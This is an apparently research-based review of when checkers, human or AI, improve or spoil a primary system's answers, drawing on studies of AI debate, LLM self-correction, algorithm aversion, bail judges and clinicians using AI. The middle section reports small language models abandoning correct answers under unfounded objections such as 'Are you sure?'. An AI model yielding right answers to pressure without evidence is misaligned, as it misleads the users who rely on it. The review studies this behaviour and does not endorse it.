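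*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) directly tested whether being better at checking answers than at solving problems makes a critic useful. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The strong models solved 60–74% of the problems and judged answers correctly 76–91% of the time. Part of that gap is automatic, since a checker that accepted every answer would be right about as often as the solver.

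All five pairs of strong and weak models had this gap, but the critic helped in only three. In those, a score that weights right and wrong answers equally was 14–16 points higher than when the solver defended its answer without a critic. In one of the three, a simpler prompt cut the improvement from 14 points to 7. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairs.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested its claims. In the three successful pairs, the judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 90% of the correct debate verdicts that Elasky and colleagues examined. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges did so in 61–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–53% with one, as they tended to summarise its opinion instead of testing it. Most of the benefit came from rejecting more wrong answers.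 The critic's opening statement supplied nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. These conditions are a hypothesis to test before deployment, because they are based on only five pairs.

### Yielding to unfounded objections

If a checker can only object, the result depends on how the primary responds. Language models often change their answers even when the objection contains no evidence. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two small models trivia questions and then challenged their answers with scripted remarks, such as a claim to be an expert or "Are you sure?" The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, but corrected a wrong answer only about 13% of the time.

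Under pressure, one model gave way most often to simple doubt, and the other to a user who claimed to be upset. So a developer can't assume wording that is safe with one model will be safe with another.

A model that never changed its answer would be no better, because it would ignore valid corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. When a user suggested a wrong answer without evidence, the models abandoned a right answer in 17–74% of cases on average, depending on the model. When given a reference note supporting the right answer, they corrected a wrong one in 54–64% of cases. The same note was less effective when the user presented it as a personal opinion.

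Training a model to resist pressure often made it less responsive to evidence. On a fact-checking task, this training made one model 33 percentage points less likely to yield to pressure, but also about 50 points less likely to accept a justified correction. Training on both goals together reduced this trade-off but did not eliminate it. Both studies used models with at most eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the rates may not carry over to larger models.

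### What predicts net rescue

A checker's value depends partly on how accurate the primary already is. Let A be the primary's accuracy, f the share of its wrong answers that the checker corrects and b the share of its right answers that the checker spoils. Accuracy rises if f × (1 − A) is greater than b × A, which means that

A < f / (f + b)

The table applies this to the small models under pressure and to two methods from *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026). In one method, a model checks its answer using stored reflections and tries again if it finds a fault. In the other, a model goes through four rounds of self-refinement without the reflections.

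| Intervention | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Helps if the primary's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored reflections | 38.6% | 4.5% | 90% |
| Self-refinement | 8.8% | 14.0% | 39% |
| Unfounded objections, Llama-3.2-1B | 14.0% | 43.1% | 25% |
| Unfounded objections, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5% | 41.8% | 23% |

The limits are only a rough guide, since f and b will change with the difficulty of the questions, but they show how a checker can become harmful just because the primary system has improved. A model with GPT-4's initial accuracy of 95.5% becomes less accurate after any review that spoils more than 4.7% of its right answers, even if the review fixes every error.

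Leaving right answers alone is therefore one of the most valuable things a checker can do. Huang and colleagues let GPT-3.5 revise its answers to commonsense questions, and its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. When they used the answer key to stop it from revising right answers, accuracy rose to 89.7%. A stricter rule for rejecting answers doesn't always protect right answers well enough. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that stricter forms of self-checking spoiled fewer right answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones, and every version spoiled more answers than it corrected. Strictness worked for Ma and Zhang's programs because agreement between the programs was a good sign that they were right.

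Checkers also tend to correct more answers than they spoil when they have new information. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of methods for reducing false statements, concludes that the value of a second pass depends on what information it has that the first lacked. Running a program, for example, provides such information. In a separate test, Ma and Zhang had gpt-oss-20b write programs and then either ran them or asked the model to predict what they would print. The actual outputs overrode 15 votes and raised accuracy by 3.3 points, whereas the predicted outputs overrode none. The 15 votes covered only five distinct problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

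The timing of a check may also matter. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds that reasoning models often correct errors when they check a step partway through a solution, while earlier research found that reviews of a finished solution mostly restate its answer. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tested automatic external checks that took about 25 milliseconds each and looked for inconsistencies while a model was reasoning. Depending on the model, these checks found a fault in 22–72% of the solutions that would otherwise have been wrong, and the model then corrected 21–51% of those. Even at the top of both ranges, about 63% of the wrong solutions would remain wrong.

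A model from a different family usually makes a better checker than the primary itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept trying until a checker accepted its answer. The improvement was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when the checker came from another family. It was greater for mathematics and logic than for factual questions. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. One possible reason self-checking helps so little is that newer models already check their work unprompted. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for two older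 families.

A checker from a different model family doesn't guarantee a net gain. GPT-4o mini, for example, did poorly on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pivotal cases, where the checker would change the answer. Across these experiments, the strongest predictor of a net gain is whether the checker is more accurate than the primary on those cases. Before giving a checker the power to override, a developer can measure this by recording the changes it proposes on questions with known answers while the primary's decisions stand.

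## When do people improve on an algorithm by overruling it?

Like an AI checker, a person who overrules an algorithm helps only if she is more accurate than it is on the cases she changes. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people are willing to follow an algorithm at all. Economists and management researchers have followed planners, managers and judges at work and compared their overrides with what the algorithm would have done. Overrides often made the results worse on average, but some people and some kinds of override made them better.

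### Algorithm aversion

People often reject an algorithm that outperforms them once they have seen it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played admissions officers at a business school and predicted the class percentile that real applicants had later reached. A statistical model predicted the same percentiles from the same data.

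Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 predictions and saw how far off they were, another saw the model's predictions and the true results, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was the better choice for every group. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in a task that involved ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that tested this, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who saw both the model's predictions and the human ones, although 83% of them had seen the model do better.

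Seeing their own errors did not have the same effect on participants. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and themselves still chose the human.

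Participants in these experiments had to use the model for every applicant or for none, whereas an overseer follows a model in most cases and overrules it in a few.

### What a little control changes

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants alter the model's predictions. The table gives the share of participants who chose to use the model in three experiments. Each participant made 20 predictions.

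| What participants could do with the model's predictions | Pupils' test scores (288 people) | Airline passengers (1,040 people) | Pupils' test scores (816 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Change ten of the 20 by any amount | 73% | 77% | – |
| Adjust each by up to 10 places | 76% | – | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 places | – | 75% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 places | – | – | 68% |

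People were much more willing to use the model when they had a little control over its predictions, and the amount of control hardly mattered. They also adjusted the predictions less than they were allowed to. In the first experiment, those who could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average.

Letting people adjust the model's predictions usually made them more accurate, but mainly because more of them used the model. In the airline experiment, people who could freely change ten predictions chose the model far more often than people who could change none, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. The first group's changes averaged 4.2 ranks, which is large for a model that was typically off by only 4.3, and those in the group who still refused the model made unusually poor predictions of their own. People who could change each prediction by at most five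 ranks did somewhat better, though that difference may be due to chance.

Letting people adjust an algorithm's output a little therefore makes sense when they are free to ignore the algorithm. An organisation that can require its use has to ask whether the adjustments improve the results. They had little chance of doing so in these experiments, because the model already used the data that the participants had.

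### Algorithm appreciation

In other experiments, people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice (163 pounds) and let them guess again. Those told that the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, and those told that it came from earlier participants moved 30%. The gap was similar for predicting a song's place in the charts (37% against 21%) and for guessing whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). The 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the result on attraction expected, on average, to see algorithm aversion.

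The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, Dietvorst's participants also preferred the model if they had seen no results. Aversion began when they saw it err. Logg and colleagues also mostly compared an algorithm's advice with other people's, whereas Dietvorst's participants mostly chose between the model and themselves. In a later experiment by Logg and colleagues, the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. National security professionals who make forecasts for a living relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and this made them less accurate.

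An overseer usually works under the conditions that produce algorithm aversion. She is an expert, she compares the algorithm with her own judgement, and she has seen the algorithm fail.

Two reviews from 2025 try to identify more generally when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to favour AI for predicting a product's sales but not for diagnosing skin cancer, even though AI does well at both, because they want a diagnosis to take account of them as individuals.

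The other review, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments. It finds an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, though aversion has shrunk almost to nothing in the most recent years. Aversion was also smaller in more realistic studies.

People oversee an algorithm better when they trust it less in cases where it is likely to be wrong. A more favourable attitude to AI doesn't make them better overseers, because although people who distrust a good algorithm overturn its correct decisions, people who admire it leave its errors in place.

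### When the pair beats both parties

People seldom overrule an AI well enough to outperform both the AI alone and people working without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations usually beat humans alone, but on average they scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they mostly involve older systems. A 2026 review by the same researchers found that the shortfall persists with generative AI.

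The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where humans alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI tended to improve on both. Where the AI was better, adding a human tended to make its results worse. Two of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | Humans alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

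If we treat the AI as the primary system, people's changes to its verdicts on hotel reviews introduced four more errors than they corrected per 100 cases. On the bird pictures, their changes corrected 17 more errors than they introduced per 100 cases. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. The likely explanation is that people can tell when the AI is wrong if they are good at the task themselves, but not if they do little better than guessing.

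In theory, an overseer who is worse than the AI overall can still help if she overrides it only where she knows better. The review suggests that people don't often manage this in experiments. Field studies are a better test of what discretion can add, because professionals often know something about a case that the AI doesn't, while participants in experiments rarely do.

The review also found that combinations did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, than on decisions. Overriding a system is a decision, so the less favourable results for decisions are the relevant ones here.

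### Sales forecasts and stock

Companies that supply shops and factories usually forecast demand with software and let planners adjust the result. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four such companies and compared the software's figures and the planners' with actual sales. At three of the four, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average.

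Large adjustments to the forecasts tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often moved the forecast in the wrong direction. This suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

A big adjustment often means that the planner knows something specific, such as a coming promotion or the loss of a large customer. A small one may be little more than tinkering. In the airline experiment, the participants had no such knowledge, and large changes were one reason for the poor results. A large change is therefore a sign of useful information only when the person making it could have some.

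Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could change the decisions of a central planning system. The overrides reduced profit by about 6% overall. But they increased profit on products in their growth stage, for which the system had little sales history, as Chen, Hu and Li (2022) note in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*.

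Chen and colleagues explain mathematically why the age of a product could matter. In their model, an algorithm proposes a number, such as a price, and a person sets a limit based on experience. If the algorithm proposes $5.10 for a gallon of petrol and the manager's limit is $5.00, because the station round the corner charges $4.80, the price is $5.00. If the algorithm proposes less than $5.00, its price stands. With a_price for the algorithm's proposal and h_limit for the manager's limit,

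final price = min(a_price, h_limit)

If the algorithm gets closer to the best price as data accumulate and the manager's rule of thumb doesn't, the limit usually brings no benefit once there are enough data, because the algorithm is then more likely to be right when the limit applies. For a new product, the data have not yet accumulated.

Chen and colleagues also identify three situations in which the limit can help no matter how much data the algorithm has. The algorithm may lack a relevant fact, such as a competitor's price. It may assume the wrong kind of relationship, for instance that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. Or its data may contain errors.

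### Wrong scores in child welfare

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect, with the help of software that scores the child's risk from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault fed the software incorrect inputs, so some of the scores the screeners saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural test of human oversight. They recalculated what the scores should have been and compared the screeners' decisions when the displayed score was right with their decisions when it was wrong.

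The screeners were more likely to go against the score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the rest of the case.

This is evidence that the screeners were selective, as an overseer must be for her overrides to help. It doesn't show that the screeners' overrides helped overall, since that also depends on how often they rejected correct scores and how those cases turned out. But it is a good argument against letting the software decide alone, because an automatic system would have acted on every faulty score.

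### Judges and bail

The most detailed field study of overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case, one of 62 judges decided whether to release the defendant before trial. A simple algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention if the risk of arrest had the top score, which happened in about 16% of cases, and release otherwise.

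Judges rejected 54% of the algorithm's recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release. So in 1,000 cases, they released roughly 86 people the algorithm would have detained and detained about 100 it would have released.

Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair to a lenient judge. If she releases more people, more of them are likely to miss court or commit a crime, even if she ranks defendants by risk perfectly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 85 of 100 defendants, they compared the people she released with the 85 whom the algorithm rated safest:

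difference = misconduct rate among those she released − misconduct rate among the same number chosen by the algorithm

A positive difference means that her discretion made decisions less accurate. The second rate has to be estimated, because some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail and had no chance to misbehave. The estimate was possible because the court assigned judges to cases practically at random.

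At the same release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

A court that wanted to let only the best judges override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges beat the algorithm, but often couldn't tell which ones. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and 110 overrides, and the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rank them reliably.

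The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar political affiliations and years of experience. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

### Managers and hiring tests

In hiring, frequent overrides were a warning sign. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, where turnover is high. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant over a green one. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer on average than those hired without it.

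Hoffman and colleagues then compared managers who had similar pools of applicants. The more often a manager went against the ratings, the sooner that manager's hires tended to leave. If managers had overruled the test mainly because they knew something useful about an applicant, those who did so more often should have had hires who stayed longer.

These results show that a company shouldn't take a manager's willingness to overrule the test as a sign of expertise. Some exceptions may still have been justified. A manager who made ten may have had good reasons for two of them, and an average over managers doesn't show which two.

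### What good overriders do differently

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges had useful information that the algorithm didn't use. For each group of judges, they built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions using only the data available to both the judges and the original algorithm. The better judges were more accurate than the algorithm that imitated them, so the extra information they used was valuable. The worse judges were less accurate than the algorithm that imitated them, so they would have done better if they had applied their own habits consistently and ignored everything else they knew.

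Both groups had much the same extra information. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. The report described the charges and the defendant's circumstances, and sometimes listed aggravating factors such as a threat to a witness. The worse judges gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an address in another state, and too little to the aggravating factors. In a survey, the worse judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

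The worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they lowered their release rate for other defendants by as much as 12 percentage points over the following work periods, according to NBER's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges' rate hardly changed. Judges can mistake an unrelated crime for new information about the next defendant.

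To improve on an algorithm, an overseer with private information must also recognise when that information is decisive. This is the problem of imagined exceptions from the broken-leg argument. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports a finding by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) that people with private information weigh an algorithm's advice naively. They tend to blend their own estimate with the algorithm's in the same proportion every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

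A planner who always goes halfway between her own forecast and the software's will adjust the software's figure too much in ordinary weeks and too little in exceptional ones. Suppose that in an ordinary week the software forecasts 100 units, she guesses 140 and sales are 100. Her forecast of 120 is off by 20, and she should have left the software's figure alone. In another week, she knows that a promotion will raise sales to 200. The software again forecasts 100, so she settles on 150 and is off by 50. She should have replaced the software's figure with her own.

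Some design changes may help. The same review cites an experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues (2025), in which cues that warned people about an AI forecast or endorsed it helped them adjust forecasts for unusual cases. Chen and colleagues describe work on predicting how long operations will take, in which Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) suggest asking experts how much they would adjust a prediction for what they alone know, instead of asking for a complete forecast. The algorithm then takes that adjustment as an input. This keeps the expert's private information and drops the part of her forecast that the algorithm does better.

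Feedback should also help, but people who can override an algorithm often get little of it. A manager never learns how the applicants she rejected would have performed. Chen and colleagues cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2022) in which a person oversees an AI through a series of tasks and never deliberately tests its accuracy. Because the overseer can override the AI whenever she doubts it, she may never learn whether she or the AI is better.

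Even complete feedback may not keep people relying on a model. In Dietvorst's experiments, participants who saw 15 of their own predictions next to the model's and the true results still came to rely on the model less. They seemed to hold each new error by the model against it more than a larger error of their own, so showing them one score for the whole series might work better than showing each error separately, though none of the five experiments tested this.

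### The price of disagreeing

Overseers may also override too little, even when they have good information, because a mistake costs them more if they made it against advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, add this to the standard theory of decisions. Let S be the loss from detaining someone who would have caused no harm, and L the loss from releasing someone who then commits a crime. A judge who wants to minimise the total loss releases a defendant when the risk of a crime is at most

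S / (S + L)

Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and the judge would suffer an extra personal loss E, such as bad publicity, if she released the defendant and he committed a crime. Her threshold falls to

S / (S + L + E)

If S is 1 and L is 4, she should release anyone with a risk of up to 20%. If E is 5, she releases only those with a risk of up to 10%. If she puts a defendant's risk at 15% after considering everything, including the recommendation, she detains him even though she knows he should go free. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should give no recommendation when it is uncertain, since the judge then has no recommendation to go against and can act on what she knows.

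Some evidence from real courts fits this account. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received algorithmic recommendations with cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shields judges from blame if something goes wrong.

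Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a contested election, and returned to their usual pattern afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so public pressure reduced overrides without making decisions noticeably more accurate.

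An organisation that punishes people for errors only when they overruled the algorithm will get fewer overrides, including fewer good ones. To avoid this, it would have to treat an error the same way whether the person followed the algorithm or overruled it.

### Aims that the outcome measure leaves out

All of these studies measure overrides against a chosen outcome, but a person may have overridden the algorithm to achieve something else. A hiring manager may prefer an applicant who will leave within a year but do excellent work until then, which would be a poor choice if measured by length of employment. A judge may release a father so that he can keep his job, knowing that he might miss a hearing.

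The objection is weakest for bail. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who releases someone out of mercy is exceeding her mandate. The researchers also checked whether judges were pursuing other goals. The results were similar when they counted only violent crimes, when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and levels of education.

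Elsewhere the law itself gives judges several aims. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* contrasts bail with sentencing, where judges must balance goals that are hard to measure, such as retribution and mercy. An algorithm that predicts reoffending addresses only part of that task. If a judge gives a dying prisoner a shorter sentence than the algorithm's risk score suggests, comparing reoffending rates can't show whether she was right.

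Even for bail, the misconduct rate leaves out the harm detention does to people. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* estimates that detention costs a defendant about $30,000 in lost earnings and government benefits alone. When judges and the algorithm are compared at the same release rate, they detain the same number of people, but the harm to those people can still differ. A judge who tries to release people with jobs could do less harm overall than the algorithm, even with a slightly higher misconduct rate.

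Human discretion is not necessarily fairer. The better judges in the bail study outperformed the algorithm on both fairness and accuracy, but they were only a tenth of the total, and the worse judges gave more weight to race. Elsewhere, child welfare caseworkers have sometimes reduced racial disparities by overriding an algorithm, while judges' overrides have sometimes disadvantaged Black or older defendants.

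A claim that overrides serve fairness can be tested like a claim about accuracy. For example, a court could compare detention rates by race under the judges and under the algorithm, among defendants of similar risk. If the aim is to protect jobs, an organization could count the jobs lost. But there is no agreed measure of mercy. The people who set the rules must decide whether a judge or manager may overrule the algorithm out of mercy before anyone can score her overrides.

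## What happens when clinicians and AI systems correct each other?

In medicine, doctors check the output of AI systems, and some software also checks doctors' decisions. Researchers have counted rescues and regressions in both arrangements, mostly in experiments with recorded or simulated cases.

### When the AI starts to fail

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether doctors notice that an AI has stopped working. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Schlicker and colleagues told them the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

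In the first block, while the AI was working well, the participants were right 81% of the time, nine points below the AI alone. They must have rejected at least nine of every 90 correct classifications by the AI, and more if they also corrected some of its errors.

Participants who judged with the AI overrode it too little once it was failing. In the last block, where every right answer required an override, they were right 58% of the time and followed the AI the other 42%. In each of the last three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than participants who judged without it.

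A common proposal is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that its answer can't become their starting point. Half of the participants worked this way, but in the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The first group's initial judgements were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they often had the right answer and gave it up.

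Deferring to the AI was reasonable given what the doctors had been told. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, she should expect the AI to be right in 86% of their disagreements. Her mistake is to keep believing the 96% figure, which she could have corrected by noticing how often she and the AI disagreed. She would disagree with an AI that is right 90% of the time on two or three recordings in ten, and with one that is always wrong on eight in ten.

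Few participants drew that conclusion. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own judgement started to fall before their trust in the AI did.

The experiment is a limited model of a hospital. The AI's performance collapsed within 40 recordings, always in the same order, and in the last block the sound also didn't match the picture on the screen. This mismatch should have been a further warning, but because of it we can't attribute the results in that block to the AI's errors alone.

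### Rejecting good advice

Doctors using a working AI have a different problem, which is to find the few cases where it is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images of eardrums twice, first alone and then three months later with an AI's diagnosis in view. For the main diagnosis, they chose between a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither.

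The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 cases. Their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they accepted the AI's advice, but in only 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it.

With three options, the doctor and the AI could both be wrong when the doctor rejected its advice. But the AI was right on 95 of the 100 images, which, together with the counts of changed diagnoses, implies that it was right in about 65 of the 104 rejected cases. It was right in 96% of the cases where doctors accepted its advice, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. Still, they would have been right about twice as often in the rejected cases if they had followed it.

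Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, found the same pattern among 22 endoscopists. The endoscopists watched 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and judged whether each showed early cancer or its precursors. The table gives the share of right answers in both experiments. The Barrett's figures are calculated from the counts of 1,034 decisions made with and without the AI.

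| Doctors | Alone | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear images, three professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Ear images, five senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| Ear images, five junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 95.0% |
| Barrett's videos, 22 endoscopists | 68.7% | 74.5% | 85.1% |

Every group did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. If the doctor is the primary, the AI's advice looks like a success, because on the ear images 384 wrong diagnoses became right and 46 right ones became wrong. If the AI is the primary and the doctor may overrule it, the same readings show doctors correcting about 35 of the AI's errors and spoiling about 100 of its right answers. The endoscopists corrected 55 errors and spoiled 165 right answers. In both experiments, doctors spoiled about three of the AI's right answers for each error they corrected.

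The endoscopists made far more errors by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice. In 154 of their 165 regressions, they had been wrong before they saw the AI's correct answer and stayed wrong afterwards. They gave up a right answer because of wrong advice only 20 times. In interviews, they often couldn't give a reason for disregarding the AI except that it "did not feel right".

One cue the clinicians could have used was whether the AI's coloured overlay, which marked suspicious areas, stayed steady or flickered. The overlay was steady in 82% of the changes that corrected an error but in only 38% of those that introduced one. The second figure rests on few cases, but a steady overlay may have been a rough sign of the AI's confidence.

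The professors were no better than the senior residents at overruling the AI. On the ear images, the professors accepted its advice in 66% of disagreements and the senior residents in 84%, and the senior residents ended up more accurate. When doctors rejected the advice, the professors were right 42% of the time, the senior residents 47% and the junior residents 17%. This comparison is weak because it includes only three professors, but it fits the algorithm aversion that psychologists have found in experts.

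Some of these figures also reflect chance and practice. In 33 of the 46 spoiled ear diagnoses, the doctor had agreed with the AI at first and then gave a different answer three months later, which Yi and colleagues attributed to ordinary variation. All the doctors read the images alone first, so practice may explain part of their improvement. The researchers also excluded every image on which two experts disagreed, which probably made both the doctors and the AI look more accurate.

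An AI that detects every severe case may still change few diagnoses. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. The software flagged all 100 severe cases, along with 18 of 50 moderate ones. Five cardiologists detected 79.4% of the severe cases without it and 83.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the cases they missed were of a less obvious type, in which the pressure difference across the valve is low. Detection of that type rose only from 66.4% to 71.7% with the software.

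No cardiologist followed the software consistently, but they all worked faster with it, by 24% on average. Some of the researchers work for the software's maker. The software's perfect score is less surprising than it sounds, because the definition of a severe case relied on the same kind of heart measurements that the software uses.

### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. To measure it, researchers need to know how often doctors would have made the same mistake without the machine. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors talk to simulated patients in 260 consultations. An AI listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some.

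When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. When it was wrong and hidden, their diagnosis still matched it 38.8% of the time, because the AI and the doctors made the same mistakes on difficult cases. Seeing the suggestion therefore explains at most the 17-point gap, which wasn't statistically significant. Counting every match with visible advice as automation bias would have overstated the bias about threefold.

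The tool still helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately hard, the doctors couldn't look anything up, and the tool's maker took part in the study.

Doctors may also find it hard to learn from experience that an AI is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an experimental drug for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. After deciding whether to treat each patient, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

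| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's effect on "highly sensitive", as judged | 69.5 out of 100 | 67.6 out of 100 |
| Drug's effect on "low sensitivity", as judged | 51 out of 100 | 47.2 out of 100 |
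| Correct answer for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients because of a false label. In the second, they judged a useless drug to be moderately effective, and more effective for the patients the AI had labelled as sensitive.

The physicians' own treatment choices made the false labels look true. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, simply because more of them got the drug. To detect the error, a physician would have had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but she typically left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. An overseer who acts on an AI's classification can therefore be left with too little evidence to test it.

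The physicians had unusually little information, with no medical history and no description of how the AI worked or whether anyone had validated it. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following a classification system can be sensible when a doctor knows nothing else about the disease. That justification is weaker for the physicians' final judgements of the drug, which they made after seeing 60 outcomes.

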